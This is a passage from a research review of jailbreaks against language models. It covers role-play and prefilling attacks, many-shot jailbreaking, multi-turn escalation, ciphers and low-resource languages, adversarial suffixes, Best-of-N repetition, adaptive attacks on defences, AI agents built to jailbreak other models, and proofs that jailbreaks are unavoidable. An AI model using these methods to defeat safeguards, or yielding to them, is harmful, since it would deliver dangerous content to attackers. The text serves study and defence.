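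In three of the models, when role play overcame a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30. The models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the difference was much weaker where the answer began. This fits the earlier evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately.

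To test whether the weakening mattered, the researchers added the missing difference back to the representations just before the answer. With the best settings, the models refused every request on which role play had worked. When the researchers instead removed the difference from plain requests, the models refused less often, and in one case the model stopped refusing 96.8% of them. The researchers ran these tests on the same requests they had used to calculate the difference, so the figures would probably be lower for new requests.

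Later experiments used new requests and a related edit, which undid the average effect of one part of the role play. Removing the effect of the fictional scene reduced harmful compliance in all four models, but it also made Llama refuse 33.5 percentage points more of the harmless requests, and Gemma 87.4 points more. The edit seems to have made refusal more likely in general, because restoring the link between recognising harm and refusing should not have affected harmless requests. The experiments show that the state just before the answer controls refusal, but not how the signal gets there from the request.

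Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of the role play's character, scene, and instructions on how to respond. Adding the instructions to the scene raised harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 percentage points. Adding the character to those two raised it by only 12.4 points. This supports the idea of competing objectives, because most of the effect came from the instructions rather than the character.

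### Pressure on how the answer opens

Once a model has started writing a helpful answer, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* by moving a phrase that invites an answer from inside the user's message to just after its end. Although the wording stayed the same, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B complied with many more harmful requests.

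The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components in each layer that carry information from one token to another. They copied the activity of one head at a time from the version that worked into the version that the model refused, and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. Only a few heads had a large effect, and the researchers switched these off one at a time. If harmful answers became more common, they called the head a safety head, and if harmful answers became rarer, a continuation head.

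Making three of Llama's safety heads five times as active reduced the attack's success rate on a set of 520 requests from 16.0% to 4.4%. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Deng and colleagues also built a method that strengthens safety heads relative to continuation heads. On another set of requests, it cut the success rate from 26% to 11%, compared with 24% when they used random heads as a control.

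This is good evidence that separate parts of the model push towards complying and refusing, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. The labels are less certain, because a "continuation head" is just an influential head whose removal makes harmful answers rarer, and it may do something other than continue text. The safety heads also did different jobs in the two models. When Deng and colleagues switched them off in Llama, the share of harmful requests that it identified as harmful fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen it stayed at 97.1%, so Qwen's safety heads seem to control refusal rather than the recognition of harm. The experiment also cut off answers after 32 tokens, so it provides little evidence about refusals that come later.

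In the strongest form of the attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. This is mainly a problem for open-weight models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that commercial developers generally don't let users write into the model's part of the conversation. Users of those services can still ask for a particular opening, as Wei and colleagues did.

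### Many examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. It exploits in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. The attack became practical when developers increased the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the limit was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some models could take a million or more by April 2024.

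Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on tasks such as insulting users and giving violent or deceitful answers. On questions that test for a malevolent personality, about 128 examples were enough for every model. The examples didn't have to share the topic of the final request, as long as they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone failed to produce deceptive answers, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception.

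The attack grew stronger in a regular way. If n is the number of examples and P the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, the results fit a power law:

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets how resistant the model is with few examples, α sets how quickly more examples reduce that resistance, and K is the lower bound on the left side. When K is zero, plotting the left side against the number of examples on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope −α.

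The table gives the probability of a harmful answer for two values of C when α is 0.5 and K is zero, treating the average as if it described a single answer. The numbers are invented to make the pattern easy to see.

| Examples in the prompt | C = 8 | C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% |

Doubling C makes the model look almost perfectly safe against a single example, but the attacker can still reach any given probability by using more examples. The doubling multiplies the number needed by 2^(1/α), which is four when α = 1/2.

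Anil and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning had this effect. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C, but neither lowered α. The researchers then trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. C rose again, while α and K hardly changed. In Anthropic's words, the training "merely delayed the jailbreak". A long enough delay could protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but the researchers doubted that this protection would last, because other jailbreak techniques reduced the number of examples needed.

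The same kind of curve appeared when models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that the attack uses ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers can't simply remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α and needed fewer examples. This is better evidence for Wei and colleagues' warning about scale than the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the Claude models came from one family and differed in size.

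As an alternative to the power law, *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) models an ideal learner that starts with a prior probability for each kind of behaviour and revises it after every example. Suppose the prior odds that the text shows an assistant who answers everything are one in a million, and each example multiplies those odds by 1.2. The odds become even after about 76 examples. If safety fine-tuning makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs about 38 more. Training adds to the number of examples needed in this model, whereas under the power law it multiplies that number. In both cases, the attacker eventually succeeds unless training also reduces the effect of each example.

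Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. Anil and colleagues found that adding warnings before and after the user's text reduced the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. They hadn't yet measured how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers were still working on defences in 2026, when *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compared the effect of the examples to gradually fine-tuning the model and countered it with one fixed safe example. But these power-law curves come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic introduced safeguards against the attack in 2024, and some of the methods it tested screen or alter the prompt before the model receives it. A newer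 commercial system could therefore block many-shot jailbreaking even if the underlying model is as susceptible as before.

### Escalation over a conversation

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Crescendo, a well-known method, begins with an innocent topic and moves step by step towards the forbidden one. Each message looks harmless by itself, and the model's later replies build on its earlier ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites a success rate above 70% for the original version.

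Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Speak Out of Turn*, measured how much the separate turns contribute. They split each of 520 harmful requests into two or more milder questions, asked a model these one at a time, and finally had it combine or reverse its answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated about 39% of the conversations with GPT-4 as harmful, compared with about 10% when the same questions came in a single message. So the gain came largely from spreading the questions over several turns, not just from the milder wording. The other models showed the same pattern.

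The absolute rates are much less certain. Llama Guard rated fewer than 9% of those GPT-4 conversations as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation system flagged none. Some disagreement is natural when no single reply is very harmful and the judge has to assess the whole exchange. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published rates for such attacks, because the studies differ in their requests, judges, turn limits and stopping rules.

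Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that conversations in English drew harmful responses at rates from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini, far above the rates for single translated requests. Those are small models from 2024. For the leading models of 2026, ADVERSA provides little evidence that long conversations are what defeats them. In one conversation, a model firmly refused the first message and then complied after the attacker reframed the request, but all the other successful attacks worked on the first turn.

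### Encodings, languages and formats

Mismatched generalisation best explains attacks that change the form of a request without adding pressure to comply, most clearly encodings. An encoding works only if the model can read it and hasn't learned to refuse requests written in it. Base64 worked on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those to Claude v1.3. ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, did worse, largely because the models couldn't decode it reliably.

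Skilled attackers evidently still find ciphers worth using. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking the safeguards of deployed systems, and 19 of the 28 disguised the input and output with a cipher. The collection doesn't show how often ciphers succeed, and it may overstate how much they help against the model itself, because they can also hide a request from a separate classifier.

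Translation attacks have weakened more. The 2026 study of multilingual attacks concluded that translating a request into a less common language no longer gets past refusals by itself. Multi-turn conversations still worked in isiXhosa and isiZulu, though less often than in English. When human translators replaced Google Translate, success rates rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu, so the models had seemed safer in these languages partly because the translations were bad.

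However, newer models don't refuse equally well in every language. *TukaBench* (2026) put harmful requests to models directly in African languages. GPT-5.2 refused between 57% and 84% of them, depending on the language, and Claude Opus 4.8 between 49% and 79%. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless or off topic, so the rate of harmful answers is lower than the share of requests the models didn't refuse.

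An attacker can also keep a request in plain English and change its grammar or the format it asks for. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to do something but answer a question about how people did it in the past. Deng and colleagues cite *ASGuard* (2026), which traced this weakness to particular attention heads and reduced it by adjusting them and training the model further. Wei and colleagues got harmful content from GPT-4 for 38% of requests by asking for an encyclopedia article, and for 34% by asking for JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The same methods worked on 0% and 9% of requests to Claude v1.3, respectively, so this weakness already depended on each developer's training in 2023.

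Published attacks can stop working on newer models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tried four established attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with 50 harmful requests, and none succeeded. The paper's own newer attack still worked in part, but was much less effective than on earlier models. Developers can evidently fix the weaknesses they know about. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' argument, which concerned scale alone and not training against particular attacks.

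### A case that fits both explanations

Wei and colleagues classify attacks that pressure a model to begin its answer in a certain way as competing objectives, because the model's tendency to continue text works against refusal. Peláez-González and colleagues classify forced openings as mismatched generalisation. They argue that a model may have learned to refuse a request, but its safety training didn't cover answers that have already started to comply.

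Both descriptions are right. Competing objectives describes what happens inside the model when it processes an input, and Deng and colleagues observed this competition in the attention heads. Mismatched generalisation describes how training set the balance between those objectives. The two therefore don't divide jailbreaks into separate groups. Zhou and colleagues use both to explain escalation over a conversation. They argue that safety data rarely covers conversations that move between topics, and that each new instruction strengthens the pull towards being helpful.

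A more useful test is to add the missing examples to the training data and see whether the weakness disappears. For forced openings, Qi and colleagues' training on half-finished harmful answers suggests that it largely does. For many-shot jailbreaking, training on the attack itself raised C but did not change α. If the cause were only a gap in coverage, this training should at least have begun to close it, even though the training prompts had no more than ten examples. Many-shot jailbreaking is therefore the stronger case of a real conflict between refusal and an ability that developers want to keep.

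### Paraphrases that nobody meant as attacks

Requests written in encodings or rare languages are far from those in a typical safety dataset. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) asked whether models also fail to refuse requests that are close to the ones in the dataset. They took 100 harmful questions from a public benchmark and had a language model paraphrase each about 1,000 times. They did not mention getting past a safeguard in the instructions, or adjust the paraphrases in response to the target model's replies.

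GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the original questions when its random sampling was off. Repeating each question 100 times with some randomness produced a harmful answer for only 3% of the questions, but at least one paraphrase got a harmful answer for 67% of them. A second method started from harmful answers written by a model without safety training and generated ordinary-looking questions to match them. At least one of these generated questions worked for 89% of the original questions.

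These figures may be too high, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had 1,000 chances per question to make a mistake. If it wrongly marked one safe reply in 1,000 as harmful, about 63% of the questions would show at least one success by accident. Requiring more successes per question largely avoids this problem. At least ten paraphrases succeeded for 38% of the questions, and at least 100 for 6%. On average, only about 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases worked, and these successes were concentrated on certain questions. If they had been spread evenly, practically every question would have had at least one.

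So a single paraphrase rarely gets past GPT-4o, but for a substantial minority of harmful questions its refusal depends on the wording. Competing objectives can't explain this well, since the paraphrases add no role or special instructions. Mismatched generalisation can, but only if the gaps in safety training include ordinary English sentences very close to ones the model refuses, as well as strange inputs like Base64 that it can barely read. Peláez-González and colleagues treat these gaps as a separate failure, a lack of robustness in areas where safety training has too few examples.

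Addepalli and colleagues suspect that newer models had been trained on the benchmark's questions, which would make the 0% on the originals misleading. GPT-3.5 and two other models answered some of the original questions, but they too answered far more of the paraphrases. A developer who tests only well-known questions could therefore mistake memorised refusals for general ones.

Ordinary wording also gets past defences that look for odd text. Tests on GPT-3.5 covered three of these defences: one deletes words that aren't in a dictionary, one substitutes synonyms, and one makes random changes to the prompt. Together with the model's own refusals, they held three earlier attacks to success rates of 21% or less, but the questions derived from harmful answers still worked for 82% to 88% of the original requests.

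## Jailbreaks found by automated search and repeated trial

Unlike Addepalli and colleagues' paraphrasing, an automated search uses the target model's responses. It scores each candidate prompt by how likely the model is to refuse, then alters the prompt and keeps the changes that lower the score. Someone writing a role-play prompt has some idea of why it might work, but a search needs only a score that responds to small changes and enough computing power to try a great many of them, so it can find text that nobody would think of writing.

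### Refusal as a score

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran the best-known search of this kind. They looked for a suffix, a string of text that follows a harmful request, and scored each candidate by

L = −log P(agreeable opening | request and suffix)

Here P is the probability that the model starts its reply by agreeing to help. If P is one in 10,000, the score is about 9.2, and if P is one half, it is about 0.7. The score covers only the opening of the reply, but safety fine-tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens, so a model that starts by agreeing often goes on to give the rest of a harmful answer. The search used gradients, so it needed white-box access. Earlier searches had been unreliable against chat models, partly because text is made of separate tokens and can't change by tiny amounts as an image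 can.

The researchers then searched for a single suffix that lowered the score on 25 requests at once. On 100 new requests, the suffix made for Vicuna-7B worked 98% of the time and the one made for Llama-2 7B worked 84% of the time. Each search had evidently found a general weakness in the model's refusals rather than a quirk in the wording of the original 25 requests.

### Transfer to closed models

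An attacker can't compute gradients for a commercial model, but can make a suffix using open-weight models and hope it also works on the commercial one. Zou and colleagues made one using four open-weight models and tried it on 388 requests. It worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4 and 37.6% to Claude 1, but only 1.8% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 1.8% for GPT-3.5, 8.0% for GPT-4 and zero for both Claude models. The paper's higher figures of 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4 count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

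Two of the four open models were versions of Vicuna, which its developers had trained on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues suspected that this training helped the suffixes transfer to OpenAI's models. It can't be the whole explanation, because one suffix also worked fairly often on Claude 1. The researchers warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working, so the figures apply only to the models of early 2023.

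*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred less, and less consistently, than earlier work had reported. Models trained on comparisons between answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search was run directly on them. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate on Llama-2 7B, which Meta also trained on human comparisons of answers, so the type of training probably isn't the only factor.

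There is much less evidence about suffixes on recent models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) extended the 2023 method to a model with 20 billion weights, but still described its effect on very large models as an open question. The clearest recent figures on transfer are for prompt injection, from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Suffixes designed to work across tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on the small Qwen3 model used to make them, 36.0% on a larger Qwen3 model, and 29.6% on one larger still. The best result outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a suffix made on an open model is now mainly a threat to closely related models.

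### Many attempts at one request

An attacker without access to the weights can simply keep trying. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 0.1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

About 4,600 attempts bring the chance to 99%. Any safeguard that fails at random has the same problem.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, randomly changing its form while keeping it understandable. For models that accept images, they wrote the request in an image, and for models that accept sound, they used recordings of people reading it aloud. The table shows how many requests eventually got a harmful answer.

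| Model | Text (10,000 attempts) | Image (7,200 attempts) | Sound (7,200 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The sound result for GPT-4o comes from a separate version made for live speech. When the researchers sent each text request once without changes, the success rates were 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. Image attacks were less successful than text attacks on every model the researchers tested with both. Sound attacks were more successful than text attacks on Gemini, so whether a new kind of input makes this attack easier depends on the input and the model.

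When an attack makes thousands of attempts, the main worry is that some replies will fool the automatic judge. Hughes and colleagues removed this worry by reading every reply that the judge had marked as harmful. However, they counted a reply as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, so some of these successes might score low on StrongREJECT.

With 500 attempts at each text request, randomly changed prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as exact repeats did, depending on the model. When sent again, the successful prompts produced harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for sound. The researchers found no clear pattern in which changes worked. A novice who needs help with many steps would have to start a new series of attempts for almost every step, and would need a way to pick out the rare useful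 reply from thousands of refusals.

### Why the average follows a power law

If ASR is the attack success rate over all the requests and N the number of attempts at each, the results of Hughes and colleagues roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers could predict the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

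This power law appears only in the average across requests, because some requests are far harder than others. For a single request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. That falls exponentially, and so much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request followed the exponential formula.

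In a hypothetical example, requests fall into three equally large groups, with success chances of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, nearly all of the first group would have succeeded, along with about 10% of the second and almost none of the third, or 37% overall. After 10,000 attempts at each, nearly all of the first two groups and about 10% of the third would have succeeded, or 70% overall. If every request instead had the average chance of about 3.4%, about 97% would succeed within 100 attempts.

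When requests vary widely in difficulty, those that still fail after N attempts are mostly those with a chance of success per attempt below about 1/N. Suppose the share of requests with a chance below a small value x is proportional to x^b. The share that still fails after N attempts is then proportional to N^(−b), and when this share is small, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to it. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this distribution produces the power law and that, under mild conditions, only such a distribution does. If b is 1/2, reducing the share that still fails to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, but it fits the explanation. Every request to it eventually succeeded, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

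Many-shot jailbreaking follows a similar formula for a different reason. Each added example changes how the model responds to the final request. Best-of-N attempts are separate conversations, and the model is as likely to refuse the last as the first.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that even the average doesn't follow a true power law. In five open models with 3 billion to 9 billion weights, b seemed to grow slowly as the number of attempts increased. Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of the success chance roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. It predicted the results of 10,000 attempts after being fitted to at most 100. If Biroli is right, forecasts from a power law will be too low over long runs. Hughes and colleagues had noticed this for the models with the highest final success rates. Most of Biroli's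 experiments altered the model's numerical encoding of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do, but a check that changed the text's characters also supported the bell-curve assumption.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested a combination of attacks and found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100 attempts. The researchers extended an existing formula by adding a group of requests with no chance of success, but it still fitted the results poorly. If such requests exist, the success rate will level off below 100% however long the attacker continues. But 100 attempts can't distinguish an impossible request from a difficult one, since a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt still has a 37% chance of failing all 100. These curves also can't settle the theoretical question of whether training could ever reduce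 the chance to exactly zero.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Developers often test defences on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, chosen and adjusted for each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

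The defences were of four kinds: some add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate filter to look for suspicious text, and some rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Only two of the 12 were tested against jailbreaks. RPO, which adds a protective text tuned against known attacks, failed on 98% of requests in the strongest test. Circuit Breakers, a form of extra safety training, failed on 100%. Hughes and colleagues had earlier defeated Circuit Breakers on 52% of requests using only random changes and repetition, so the measured strength of a defence can depend heavily on the attack.

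The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection, with similar results. The failure rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95% for two that rely on instructions, and from 2% to 96% for Meta SecAlign, which relies on training. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. MELON, which uses a hidden check, failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know how it worked and 95% against those who did.

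Testing a new defence on a fixed set of attacks is misleading because the attacks were developed against earlier systems, and the defence's developers can study them or even train on them. A good score may show only that the defence recognises those attacks. Real attackers see the defence first and then look for something it misses.

Surviving an automated adaptive attack doesn't prove safety either. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

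These results are strong evidence that the original tests were inadequate, but weaker evidence about how jailbreak defences compare, since only two defences were tested against jailbreaks and the test conditions varied. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether an attack could defeat each defence, not how much effort it would take.

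### AI models as attackers

A language model can replace the human attacker, talking to the target and changing its approach after each reply. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models general instructions to jailbreak nine other models. They tested 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations and reported an overall success rate of 97%.

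That figure means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. The results for individual targets are more informative. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and 61% to GPT-4o, but only 3% to Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, each target gave answers with the highest harm score to at most about 4% of them, so the conversations made a large difference.

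The attackers' success rates also varied. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B managed only 13%, often because it revealed its strategy to the target or began trying to prevent the jailbreak. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. It found that more capable models were better attackers, and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Differences in safety training also matter. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers broke Llama 3.1 70B on only 33% of the requests, even though it was older than all of them.

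AI agents can also design the search algorithms. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents such as Claude Code a library of existing attack algorithms and had them write and test new ones. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that judges whether messages are safe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best of 33 existing algorithms fooled it 47.5% of the time. The agents' best algorithms reached 75% in one run and 80% in another.

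Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning published ideas, and agents without the library did much worse. The attack also required the target's weights. Getting a request past a filter is only part of a jailbreak, because the model behind the filter still has to answer. But the result strengthens Nasr and colleagues' argument, because developers have less excuse for testing only against old attacks if an agent can tailor a new one to their defence without much human work.

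Success rates against weaker models don't carry over to the best ones, though. An AI agent jailbroke Meta's Llama Scout 85% of the time, but Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* cautioned that this reveals little about current frontier systems. The agent's developer also said that the model directing the attacks sometimes refused, as the attacker in ADVERSA did.

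### What a live service can do

Laboratory tests usually let the attacker try as often as the budget allows. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit the number of attempts, close suspicious accounts and patch attacks once it learns of them. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the account closed, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, even with no other limit on attempts. The attacker would need 11 accounts on average, so bans make repeated trial slower and more expensive but not impossible.

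*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against the classifiers protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. AISI attacked OpenAI's system from accounts that were exempt from bans, and it acknowledges that OpenAI would probably have closed ordinary accounts after repeated warnings. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because a system that judges each exchange alone can't detect a search. AISI shared its results before publication, and both companies added protections against the attack.

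This is a fair objection to treating laboratory success rates as an ordinary user's odds of success. It applies less to a universal jailbreak, because the long search happens only once. Someone who has the prompt may need only a few attempts, so limits on repeated attempts offer little protection until the company finds and blocks the prompt.

Some live systems now withstand a good deal of automated testing. In tests by Timm and colleagues, summarized in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), several hundred thousand automated prompts to four leading models produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost of finding one differed more than a hundredfold between the two pairs. The testing toolkit built its attacks from known techniques, and FAR.AI warns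 that a skilled attacker who learned from each result could probably find more.

None of these limits apply to an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers. They can repeat a request as often as they like, nobody can close their account, and fixes in later versions won't change the copy they already have.

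## Arguments that no aligned model can be free of jailbreaks

Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, but past successes don't prove that the next model must have one too. Several groups of researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. Their proofs are all conditional and apply to real models only if those models meet the premises, though people often cite them as showing that jailbreaks are unavoidable.

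### Bringing out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a passage, P₋ and P₊ are the passage's probabilities under the bad and good sources, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. The two sources need not be separate parts of the network. Pretraining text comes from many places, some of them toxic, and the mixture sorts these places into two groups. Safety fine-tuning makes α small.

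A prompt changes the weights. If the prompt s looks more like the bad source's text than the good source's, the model becomes more likely to continue as the bad source would. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad source become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence typical of the bad source adds, on average, more than some fixed amount β to the logarithm of the second ratio. One unit of this evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If α is one in a million and each sentence supplies one unit, the odds become even after log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 sentences, or about 14. The theorem itself guarantees bad behaviour with a slightly longer prompt, of length

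(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good behaviour), and ε is how close the model's average score must come to that of the bad source. For ε = 0.1, the attacker in the example needs 18 sentences. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only seven more sentences.

Other defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A protective system prompt adds length roughly in proportion to its own. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β. In a conversation, the model's early refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

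Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract text from the bad source in a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to show a bad trait, such as being disagreeable, and used the copy's text as the prompt. The original model began to show the trait after about three sentences, close to the number the theory predicted from their fitted values. Across their experiments, they estimated α at less than one in 60 million, but β at between 5 and 20, so each sentence was very strong evidence. β was also about five times as high in the chat model as in the pretrained one. They suggest that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out. However, they tested only attitudes, and a model that can be prompted to express disagreeable opinions may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

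The assumption that α is above zero is plausible, because language models give almost any text some small probability. The theorem depends much more on the premise that the bad source stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one, sentence after sentence. A model might instead produce one harmful sentence in a million, at random, whatever came before. An attacker could still get a harmful sentence by trying a million times, but no prompt would improve the odds, because one harmful sentence wouldn't make another more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because it contains no persistent bad source.

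Many-shot jailbreaking suggests that the models of 2023 and 2024 did contain something of the kind, since each added example made a harmful answer more likely. Training that reduced the effect of each example would undermine the premise, but the training Anil and colleagues tried did not reduce it. Wolf and colleagues mention limiting prompt length as another possible protection, but with their estimates of α and β, the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make the model nearly useless.

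### More harmful answers than safe ones

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, base their argument on the number of possible answers. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker may rewrite the query but not the concept. Suppose the model has n possible answers for a given concept, some harmful and some safe. Its response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, which can be treated as a point in a space of possible responses. The harmful zone contains every point where the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. This p should be small, because an attacker who repeats the prompt about 1/p times can expect one harmful answer.

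Pretraining text contains a great many ways to phrase a harmful answer, and people can write only so many safe ones. If 90 of 100 possible answers are harmful and p is 1%, a point is safe only if all 90 together have a probability below 1%. Very few points meet this condition, so the harmful zone fills almost the whole space. In a space with many dimensions, most of the safe zone also lies close to the harmful zone. An attacker who can move the response a distance ε by changing the query will therefore usually get there. The theorem puts the chance of a jailbreak at no less than

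1 − γ × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and a increases with the number of harmful answers. The factor γ compares the models that training produces with models scattered evenly over the space. It is large if training concentrates models in the part of the safe zone that the attacker can't reach.

Su and colleagues assume that harmful answers remain among the model's possible responses after safety fine-tuning. This is reasonable for the usual methods, which penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and it agrees with the evidence that harmful knowledge survives. Their assumption that an attacker can move the response by ε is harder to accept. Safety fine-tuning is supposed to make a model respond to the concept however the user phrases the query, and if it succeeded, ε would be close to zero. The theorem assumes the attacker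 can move the response this far, which is much of what a proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable would have to show.

The argument from volume also has a gap, because a model can give nearly all its probability to a few refusals even if harmful answers are far more numerous. Training doesn't spread models evenly. If it put every model beyond the attacker's reach, γ would be so large that the formula would give zero or less, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, which they named "Jailbreak is unavoidable", fails when training concentrates models in an extremely safe area.

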